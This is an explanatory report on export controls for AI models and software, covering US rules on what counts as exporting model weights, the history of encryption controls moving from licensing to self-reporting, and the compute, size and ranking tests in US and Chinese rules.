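# Export controls on AI models and software: licensing versus self-reporting

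## What counts as exporting a model, and what can a government require first?

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments developed them for weapons and for "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military uses. They later applied them to encryption software, to the chips that train AI systems and, since January 2025, to AI models. A government can require licensing, where the exporter must get permission before exporting, or self-reporting, where the exporter decides for itself whether the rules allow the export and informs the government before or after exporting. Most regimes use both.

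It is usually clear when a machine tool has been exported, but less clear when an AI model has. Suppose a developer in California has trained a large AI model. Its main asset is the model's weights, which are learned numbers stored in files. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer copies the weights to a contractor-run data centre in Frankfurt. It sells customers in Tokyo and Nairobi access through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send questions to the model and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It employs an engineer in its San Francisco office who is an Indian citizen and works on the training code. It also publishes a smaller model, including the weights, for anyone to download.

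US law has traditionally counted the copy in Frankfurt and the engineer's access to the code as exports, but not the API sales or the public download. This seems odd at first, because the engineer never leaves California and the download may reach every country with an internet connection.

### The four acts under US law

The governing statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules under it, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

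BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports to include shipments and transmissions out of the United States "in any manner", so sending model weights electronically to a contractor in Frankfurt is an export. US-origin items remain subject to the regulations wherever they are, so later transfers are covered too. Copying the weights from Frankfurt to Singapore is a reexport, and giving them to another German company is an in-country transfer, which means a change of user or use within one foreign country.

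Sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Frankfurt without exporting anything. This exception ordinarily wouldn't cover running the model there, because servers ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to use them. Knowingly giving someone a password or other means to open controlled files requires the same permission as giving them the files, so the developer can't avoid the rule by sending the password later.

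The engineer's case is what lawyers call a deemed export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the engineer read the code on a screen, or explaining it in conversation, is enough to count as a release. The rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights are hard to place under this rule because they are neither human-readable source code nor a compiled program in the ordinary sense. When BIS first listed model weights, in January 2025, it classified them as technology, but it has since removed the entry. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also notes that "technology" in the EAR means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, so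 anyone who applies the word to a model should be able to name that item.

Selling API access is a form of remote access, the use of a model or computer over a network without receiving a copy. The traditional view that remote access is not an export rests on a few BIS advisory letters. BIS (2009) reasoned in an opinion on cloud computing that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service falls outside the EAR and the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. However, any non-public software or manuals the provider sends can still be exports. A provider also needs a licence if it knows its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, because the rule on such work covers services too. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to finished applications, because the foreign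 user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back without receiving the software.

It is unclear how far these letters can be relied on. Each responds to one inquirer's specific facts, and the 2014 letter includes the caveat that there "may be export of technology in this context" without explaining when. That caveat matters more for a model that can write working attack code than for a storefront application. Companies still relied widely on the letters, as Mayer Brown notes, until the Commerce Department treated API access as an export in a June 2026 letter to the developer Anthropic. That interpretation is now disputed. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill the U.S. House passed in January 2026, would expressly bring remote access under ECRA.

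The smaller model is exempt for a different reason. eCFR's *Published*, the section of the EAR on public material, excludes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. A download limited to approved applicants who are forbidden to share the files would not clearly qualify. The exclusion covers certain encryption software only if it first meets extra conditions, and it does not cover files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm.

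Under the exclusion, a developer might need a licence to send a file to one company in a restricted country but not to publish the same file to the whole world. An exporter can therefore end the government's control over an item by publishing it. The firearms exception shows that BIS can narrow the exclusion by regulation, though any attempt to do so for model weights would meet free speech objections.

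### How a control is built

Classifying an act as an export determines only whether the EAR apply to it. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and how the recipient will use it.

Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first digit and letter describe the item. In 5D002, the entry for encryption software, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. In 4E091, the entry BIS created for the weights of the most advanced closed models, the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a licence.

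The EAR sorts destinations into country groups, and the same item may need a licence for one group but not another. Rules on end use and end user can require a licence even when the item and destination alone would not. BIS names companies and institutions on an Entity List, and it requires licences for exports that the exporter knows will serve specified purposes, such as weapons programmes. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking obvious questions. BIS can also tell a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for specified exports.

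An end-use rule can cover conduct that falls outside the definition of an export. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an example. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS attached this condition to the hardware, so it did not have to call the remote use an export.

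The same rule formally removed 4E091, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. So the copy in Frankfurt is now an export that ordinarily needs no licence, unless another entry covers the weights or BIS has written to the developer. The developer may need a licence to send the same files to a company on the Entity List.

BIS's *Penalties* lists a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. The maximum civil fine, which rises with inflation, was $374,474 in 2025 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from taking part in one with it. For a company that depends on foreign sales, this may be the worst of the three. The U.S. Code reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations but does not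 limit civil fines this way, so an exporter that misreads the list in good faith can still be fined. Self-reporting relies on penalties more than licensing does because no official reviews the export beforehand.

### From a ban to no duty

Governments have several options between banning an export and ignoring it. These differ in who decides whether the export goes ahead, when the government finds out about it, and whether the government can still intervene at that point.

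| Requirement | Who decides | When the government learns of the export | Can it stop the export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The government, once, for all cases | Only by detecting a breach | It has already forbidden it |
| Individual licence | The government, case by case | Before, from the application | Yes, by refusing or setting conditions |
| Licence exception (US) or general authorisation (Europe) | The exporter, against published conditions | Before or after, if the conditions include registration or reports; otherwise perhaps never | Yes, by suspending the permission, if it knows of the export in time |
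| Notification with a wait | The exporter, unless the government objects | Before, by a fixed number of days | Yes, during the wait, if the law lets it object |
| Registration | The exporter | Before, often only in outline | Only under some separate power |
| Report after the fact | The exporter | Afterwards, sometimes by months | No, though it can act on the next one |
| No duty | The exporter | By chance, or through its own inquiries | Only by changing the rules |

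Self-reporting covers the middle of this range, where the exporter decides and the government is told. The order is approximate, because a licence exception with no reporting duty can leave officials knowing less than a registration scheme would. Officials still have considerable power over the exception on paper. According to BIS's *License Exceptions*, an exporter that uses one thereby certifies that it meets every condition. BIS may suspend the exception without notice, halt a shipment at any stage, or require a particular exporter to give notice before using it again. BIS can therefore move one company from the third row of the table to the fourth without changing the rule for anyone else.

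A control's name is a poor guide to its strictness. A licence requirement is a ban in practice if officials have a policy of refusing applications. Officials grant China's "automatic licence" as a matter of course once the exporter files for it, so in terms of who decides, it is much closer to registration. A single rule can also combine several kinds of control. The November 2026 chip rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster describes an exclusion for qualifying recipients with US headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction.

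Even strict licensing starts with the exporter, who must conclude that the item is on the list or that the recipient is a problem before applying for a licence. Exporters normally reach that conclusion themselves, a step known as self-classification, though they can ask BIS to classify an item. An agency that licenses every listed export therefore still sees only the exports that somebody thought were listed, plus those its investigators find. Licensing and self-reporting are less different than they sound, and they differ mostly in what happens after the exporter has decided that a rule applies.

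### Why software is harder to control than goods

Most of these export controls developed around physical goods. A machine tool is expensive to duplicate and travels through a port, where BIS can order a carrier to unload it. It also wears out, which gives the supplier's government some leverage over the buyer through spare parts. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, don't wear out, and cross no customs post when transferred. If a copy reaches the wrong recipient, no one can recover it or even learn how many further copies exist.

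US law has a partial substitute for recall for commercial software that needs a licence key to run. The key carries the same export classification as the program, so if BIS later adds the customer to the Entity List, the vendor must obtain an export licence before renewing the key. This control does not apply to a plain file of model weights, which needs no key.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey see a precedent in the American encryption controls of the 1990s (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). They report that the lesson usually drawn from those controls is that export controls work poorly against software that people can copy and share at almost no cost. They add that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raise the same problem.

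Both camps start from these facts. Supporters of licensing argue that because an exported model cannot be recalled, the only useful time to check an export is before it happens. Supporters of self-reporting argue that because there is no border at which to stop a model, a licence requirement stops only the exporters who would have obeyed anyway, so a government does better to collect information cheaply from everyone. These arguments do not strictly conflict, since a government could find that a single bad transfer can do great harm and that licensing would catch only a small share of bad transfers.

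Neither inference fully applies to API access. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can cut off one customer or all of them after the service has begun. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the events of June 2026 that a government order can withdraw such a model at any time and without notice. Withdrawal ends users' access to the model, though it does not undo what they have already done with its answers. The government therefore keeps the most power to intervene after a sale when the sale is of API access, which American export law had traditionally left alone.

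## How did encryption exports move from licences to self-reporting?

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States has spent more than thirty years deciding how to control its export, which makes it the longest test of licensing against self-reporting for software. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still requires a licence to send encryption items to any country except Canada, but a licence exception covers most of them, and the maker of an ordinary consumer product may not have to notify the government at all. Officials kept the licence requirement but widened the exceptions to it in steps between 1996 and 2021.

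### From munition to commercial product

Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption under the same rules as tanks and missiles. A company needed a licence to export it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes intercepting foreign communications, advised on the applications. Whether a product could be exported depended largely on the length of its key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. From 1992 mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be exported after a quick review, while stronger products generally could not. Netscape therefore offered its web browser in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

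A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 networked workstations. The rules were also hard to apply to source code, because people can print it. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a cryptography textbook containing source code but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk.

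In December 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List. This changed the licensing agency, but the items still needed a licence for every destination except Canada, according to BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010). The move also loosened the 40-bit limit by letting companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery, a system that would let officials with legal authority obtain a user's key. The official reasons, given in a Federal Register notice (1997), were that stronger products would protect privacy and intellectual property, help electronic commerce grow, and keep American manufacturers competitive "during the transition to a key management infrastructure".

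That transition never happened. Few customers wanted a product with a spare key for the government. At the end of 1998, the administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger products to banks, insurers and some other buyers. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

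The largest step came on 14 January 2000, when companies could begin exporting encryption of any key length to non-government buyers in most countries after a single technical review of the product. After the same review, they could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. Most exporters of stronger products had to report their sales afterwards. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), renamed BIS in 2002, also released reviewed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from the encryption controls. Partly to "take into account the 'open source' approach to software development", it eased the rules on published source code so that a publisher had only to email the government a copy or the code's location. In September 1999, the White House had presented the policy as a balance between commerce, privacy, law enforcement and national security.

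Two follow-up rules loosened the controls further. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued in October, removed the waiting period for sales to the European Union and eight other countries, because European governments were planning their own licence-free zone and officials did not want American firms to fall behind. In June 2002, BIS (2002) let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, after a 30-day review.

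### Why licensing gave way

By the late 1990s foreign buyers could get strong encryption from outside the United States. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, at least 167 of them with strong algorithms. The count didn't measure quality or sales, but American firms behaved as if the competition was real. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American vendor, opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption written by local programmers. In October 2000 the US government chose a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers as its new encryption standard.

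Publication also weakened the controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email-encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

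Estimates of what the controls cost varied widely. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer-company chief executives, warned in the mid-1990s that American firms could lose up to $60 billion in revenue by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the loss to the economy at between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council, which had studied the question for Congress in 1996, found the cost hard to estimate with confidence, but thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum for the market that the controls affected. Nobody could check the larger figures, because they were forecasts of what would happen if the controls stayed in place, and the controls did not.

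The Council's main conclusion, which did not depend on lost sales, was that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm because it protects banks and telephone networks from criminals and foreign spies. Its committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. Later research supports that reasoning. In 2015 researchers showed that the FREAK and Logjam attacks could force many web connections to use the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which servers still accepted about fifteen years after the rules had changed.

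By 1999 more than 250 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports. That May, an appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that the licensing of source code unlawfully restrained speech, though the court later withdrew the decision for rehearing. The White House announced its new policy four months after the ruling. The licences were adding little security because encryption was also available from foreign suppliers, but the bill and the lawsuit probably explain why officials gave way when they did.

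### From review to self-classification

After 2000 most companies no longer needed a licence, but many still had to wait. The maker of a typical product submitted it for review, waited 30 days, and often then had to report its sales twice a year. In June 2010 BIS removed most of these requirements. A company now registered once, by answering seven questions about itself and its products, and received a number from BIS's electronic system. It could then immediately export any product it had classified as less sensitive, and it listed those products in a report the following February. BIS said the new permission would "operate like a bulk license for the company's products".

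BIS argued that loosening the control would benefit national security because officials could concentrate on sensitive products, collect information more efficiently, and keep American encryption competitive. The rule did tighten one area by requiring a licence to export software that can attack or disrupt networks to government buyers outside a list of close allies. BIS also removed many products from the encryption list, including games, industrial robots and refrigerators, because encryption was incidental to what they did.

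BIS also dropped the registration requirement in September 2016, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The rule mainly carried out list changes agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls. Its section titled "Information Security Update and Simplification" moved the registration questions that BIS still wanted answered into the annual report. It also raised the speed at which network equipment counted as sensitive from 90 to 250 megabits per second, and opened sales of that equipment to less sensitive foreign government bodies.

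The last large step took effect on 29 March 2021. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended the annual report for most mass-market products and the email notice for most published source code. It also let companies classify mass-market chips and similar components themselves. BIS wanted to reduce the burden on exporters while meeting its security and foreign policy aims. *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a note by the law firm Goodwin, called the end of the source-code notices "a subtle but important win for free speech".

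### What a company must do today

Most of these exports use License Exception ENC, set out in BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. It does not cover the most heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and North Korea. For other destinations, the exporter's duties depend mainly on the product. "Non-standard cryptography" in the table means secret or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has published.

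| Product | Before exporting | After exporting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mass-market product with standard cryptography | The company classifies it | No report |
| Ordinary product that is not mass-market; mass-market chips and similar components | The company classifies it | One entry in an annual report |
| Cryptographic libraries and chips that are not mass-market; products with non-standard cryptography | Classification request, then 30 days' wait outside allied countries | Usually no report |
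| Digital forensics and advanced network-analysis tools | Classification request, then 30 days' wait outside allied countries | Sales report twice a year |
| Fast network equipment, customised encryption, network penetration tools, code-breaking tools | Classification request, then 30 days' wait for most sales outside allied countries; a licence for some or all governments there | Sales report twice a year |
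| Published source code with standard cryptography | Nothing | Nothing |
| Published source code with non-standard cryptography | Email giving its location or a copy | A new email if the location changes |

An encrypted messaging app offered through the usual app stores qualifies as a mass-market product if it uses published algorithms, people can install it without help, and they cannot easily change its encryption. The company offering it can classify it under 5D992, a category outside the special encryption controls, and export it the same day. Since 2021 the company has not had to file an annual report. If the app is free, BIS guidance treats it as publicly available, and it falls outside the EAR once the company has classified it.

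Other designs would put the company in a stricter category. If its engineers invented a cipher and kept the details secret, it would have to file a classification request for the app. It might also have to file one if it sold businesses server software that handled encrypted calls for more than 2,500 devices, because that could count as network infrastructure.

Suppose a company makes a gateway that encrypts traffic between a telephone operator's data centres with 256-bit keys at 10 gigabits per second, forty times the speed threshold. The company files a classification request through BIS's electronic system and attaches a technical questionnaire. The questionnaire covers the product's algorithms, key lengths and key management, the protocols and programming interfaces it supports, any encryption components from other suppliers, and what stops users from altering the encryption. The company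 also supplies the source code for any proprietary algorithm in the product.

A company can ship to customers in allied countries such as Germany and Japan as soon as it has filed its request. For customers elsewhere, it waits 30 days. If BIS hasn't objected by then, the company may sell to private buyers and less sensitive government bodies, though BIS can pause the wait while it seeks more information. The company needs a licence to sell to an army or intelligence agency outside the allied countries, and BIS can grant a single arrangement that covers unlimited quantities for four years. The company's sales reports, due each February and August, list each direct buyer's name and address, the item and the quantity. They can leave out sales to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The company has to file another request for a new algorithm, but not for routine patches.

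Encrypted database software that a vendor sells only to large businesses, for example, falls between these cases. The vendor classifies it and can export it immediately, then includes it in the annual report by 1 February. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* requires a plain spreadsheet file with one line per product. Each line gives the product's name, model number, manufacturer, control category, legal basis for export and type, along with contact details and whether the product has foreign encryption components or foreign manufacturing sites, but does not identify any customer. The vendor reports each product once, and in a year with no new products it emails to confirm that nothing has changed.

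License Exception ENC also covers deemed exports inside companies. An American firm can share encryption code with its foreign employees for internal work without review, unless they are nationals of the most restricted countries. The engineer from India in the earlier example would not need a licence to work on the code.

### What the government receives, and at what cost

Every classification request and report goes to both BIS and what the regulations call the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, whose email address in the 2021 rule belongs to the NSA. Little is public about how the NSA uses the filings, but their contents suggest what it can learn. It can learn how a piece of network equipment protects data from the questionnaire, before most foreign customers have bought the equipment, and which of them bought it from the sales reports. It learns much less from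 the annual report and nothing from the maker of an ordinary messaging app.

Self-reporting had a more limited aim than the licensing it replaced. The licences of the early 1990s were meant to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, and the government gave up that aim for consumer products. It kept the power to refuse exports for a small set of products and buyers, and for a somewhat larger set it required only that exporters report what they sold.

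The paperwork is modest by official estimates. In its 2025 submission *License Exceptions and Other Authorizations*, BIS estimated that all exporters together file 200 encryption sales reports a year, which take 4,000 hours, or 20 hours each. It put annual self-classification reports at 750 filings and 1,031 hours, or less than an hour and a half each. At BIS's assumed $38 an hour, the sales reports cost about $152,000 a year. These estimates may be unreliable, because the same table still includes 360 filings for the registration that BIS abolished in 2016. They also leave out any sales that a company loses while it waits.

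Older estimates are no better a guide to how the burden of the rules changed, because the duties differed each time. When Commerce took over encryption exports in December 1996, its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* forecast 3,000 respondents and 7,720 hours a year. By 1999 the department expected only 200 respondents and 650 hours, and BIS's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2006) gave 635 respondents and 4,507 hours.

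BIS's forecasts for individual rule changes are more useful. In 2010 BIS expected sales reports to fall from 400 a year to fewer than 100, and applications to export encryption technology to fall by about 60 per cent. In 2021 it calculated that three-quarters of self-classification filings covered only mass-market products and that 80 per cent of those used standard cryptography, so the rule change would remove 60 per cent of filings. It also expected notices about published code to fall by 80 per cent. None of these figures measures how many companies misclassified a product or never filed, which matters most in a system that relies on exporters' own judgement.

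### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who doubt that licences can control AI models often cite encryption as a precedent. Encryption mainly protects its user, and BIS fears that enemies and criminals will use it to keep their secrets. The first difference is that a capable model can help its user attack someone else. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group had a commercial coding agent do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

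Among the products covered by the encryption rules, tools that penetrate networks or break codes are a closer parallel to such a model than the messaging app is. BIS never let companies classify these tools themselves. Their makers must file a request and report sales, and they need a licence for many government buyers. They also lose the exception if they know that a buyer will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. A regulator who followed this precedent would treat a model that writes working attack code like a penetration tool, and could still let companies classify ordinary models themselves.

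Supply abroad also differs. In 1999, foreign customers had hundreds of alternatives to American encryption products. Today the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the American share of the world's AI computing cluster performance at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at about 15 per cent. By refusing licences, the United States can therefore withhold more from most countries than it could with encryption, but less from China, the main target of its technology controls, because China is the other large producer.

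A lone programmer also could not build a frontier model the way Zimmermann built PGP. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training at the leading edge grows two to three and a half times each year. But only the developer bears that cost, and once it publishes the weights, the situation starts to resemble encryption in 1999. Gomes reports that by 2025 the download site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that free tools let people run compressed versions on home computers. He argues that no single country's restrictions can contain such models, and that restrictions may push users from monitored services to unmonitored ones. His evidence for that shift comes largely from chip smuggling and from employees who use banned chatbots, so it is only suggestive about model licences.

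Even a large supply of open-weight models does not undermine the case for licensing as much as foreign ciphers did. A good 128-bit cipher was strong enough for almost any customer, so once foreigners had one, there was little left to withhold. Models keep improving, and in July 2026 British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was still well behind the best closed models at developing attack code. Requiring export licences for the newest closed models could delay foreign access to their capabilities, whereas encryption licences had largely stopped causing such delays by 2000.

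Self-classification also worked for encryption because a company could find most of the answers, such as the algorithm, key length and data rate, in its own product specification. Even so, officials abandoned key-length limits of 40, 56 and 64 bits within about ten years. The developer of an AI model knows how much computing power went into training it, but has to test the model to find out what it can do, and users may discover more capabilities after its release.

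## How does a rule decide which AI models are covered?

Licensing and self-reporting both begin with self-classification, so either regime needs a test that a developer can apply before exporting a model and that officials can repeat later with the same result. The test can measure the computation used to train the model, its size, its rank against rival models, or its capabilities.

In January 2025, the United States chose training compute as the test for its first licence rule on model weights. In October 2026, China proposed using compute, size and rank as alternative tests.

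### The American rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, created the classification 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS controlled the weights rather than the program code because the code is often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Anyone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a commercial chatbot from helping with weapons. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar ones.

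Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country, including allies. The outcome of an application depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS listed 18 partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It would presume denial for any company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, were outside the United States and those partners. BIS argued that a single diversion could be extremely damaging because a terrorist group that obtained one copy could keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

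Under an exception, companies from the United States and the 18 partners could receive the weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, as long as the facility storing them met BIS's security conditions. The developer in the earlier example could therefore have kept its copy with a German contractor in Frankfurt and another in an American-owned data centre in Nairobi. Sending the weights to a Kenyan-owned data centre in Nairobi would have required a licence, which BIS expected to refuse. The Indian engineer in San Francisco would not have needed a licence, because the rule exempted permanent employees of companies from the listed countries. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the regulatory text as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

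The security conditions required the facility to meet the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows. The operator had to vet staff who had unescorted access, and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. It also had to store the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast information could leave through every interface that led to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months at its normal rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed API. That condition applied even to quite slow connections. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about one terabyte, which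 a connection carrying 63 kilobytes a second would move in six months.

BIS also claimed authority over some models that foreign companies train abroad. It treated the chips as part of a factory and the weights as the factory's product. If a French company trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, and the company would have needed an American licence to send them to a Brazilian customer. The law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) notes that the same applied to versions the company had fine-tuned or compressed. BIS reasoned that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The rule would not have covered a developer that had enough chips made without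 American technology.

The rule did not restrict API access. BIS wanted foreign customers to use the best American models while the weights stayed in secure buildings.

Exporters never had to comply with any of this. BIS had given them until 15 May 2025 to comply, but announced that same month that it would rescind the rule. It formally did so on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirmed that the agency had never enforced the rule. BIS kept a few of the chip provisions, but Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the parts it removed, so the Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for model weights. The entry is still the most detailed legal test for AI models that the United States has written for export purposes. But since no exporter had to apply it, nobody knows how many licence applications it would have produced, or how companies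 would have classified borderline models.

### Counting the operations

The technical notes to 4E091 explained how to count. During training, a model processes text in fragments called tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, so each weight accounts for six operations per token. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, this gives:

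operations = 6 × N × D

BIS's worked example used a simple network in which every weight handles every input. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, N should be the number of active parameters, those a given token passes through.

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a quarter of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered the model. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The rule would have covered that model if its developer kept the weights private.

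The developer had to count the compute used in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but could leave out the compute used to collect and sort the data. It has these figures in its own records, and BIS pointed out that developers of the largest models fix a compute budget before training starts. A company could therefore know months before a model existed whether it would need a licence to export it. A size test can give as much warning, because the developer sets the number of parameters when it designs the model, but a ranking or a capability test can only be applied once the model exists.

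### Why the threshold moved

4E091 did not cover published weights because the export rules generally exclude published technology, but BIS also defended the exclusion as policy. Small companies and safety researchers depend on open-weight models, and BIS judged that the benefits to them outweighed the risks for now. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

If a developer trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private, the new model was also exempt from 4E091 unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a moving benchmark figure, whichever was higher. BIS described this as a relatively small amount of additional training, although 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations is slightly more than the entire training run of the 200-billion-parameter model above.

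That benchmark figure came from a further exemption, for closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS argued that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. Officials would use a combination of common benchmarks to identify the most advanced open model. They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt.

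The exemption made no difference at first. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 and which was among the largest open-weight models of its time, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the estimate would have been well below 10²⁶. If a company later published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the closed model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would become exempt that day without any change to it. The limit on further training of open models would also triple, from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁵.

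The National Law Review describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" with each open release. Gomes calls it a ratchet effect, which is apt because BIS stipulated that the figure should not fall when training methods improve, to give exporters certainty. Under this approach, a foreign laboratory could loosen the American control by publishing a strong model, even if Washington opposed the release.

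The exemption also had a drafting flaw. BIS justified it by comparing how powerful models were, but the legal text compared how many operations were used to train them. A closed model can be more powerful than an open one trained with the same number of operations because, as BIS observed elsewhere in the rule, closed developers often have better private methods. In the example, a company with such methods could use 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that clearly beat the best open one, and the model would still be exempt. The reasoning about theft also has a gap, because a closed model could score below the best open model on general benchmarks but above it at writing attack code, which would give a thief who wanted attack code good reason to steal it.

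### China's three tests

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of restricted exports, and required exporters to register these technologies in the meantime (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The list covers large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. DIGITIMES expects the proposal to define restrictions more clearly for Chinese AI companies with overseas plans (*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026).

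The draft would cover a large model if it was trained with 10²⁶ operations, had 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten. The compute threshold is the same as the American one. The other two criteria would also cover models trained with less compute.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows why a regulator might want all three tests. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active for each token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, and the parameter count is also well under 2 trillion. But the model soon entered the top ten of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, so it would have met only the ranking test.

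A ranking keeps pace with progress without anyone amending the rule, but it is the least predictable of the three for an exporter. Whether a model is covered depends on which ranking is used and on what day, and a model can enter or leave the top ten because of what rivals release. The difference between tenth and eleventh place may be meaningless. A ranking also doesn't measure absolute danger. If American companies held the top ten places, the test would cover no Chinese model, however capable.

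Counting parameters is much easier, since anyone with the files can do it. But the total is a weak guide to capability in a mixture-of-experts model, where a developer can add experts with little extra computing and without making each answer much better. A company could also stay under the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

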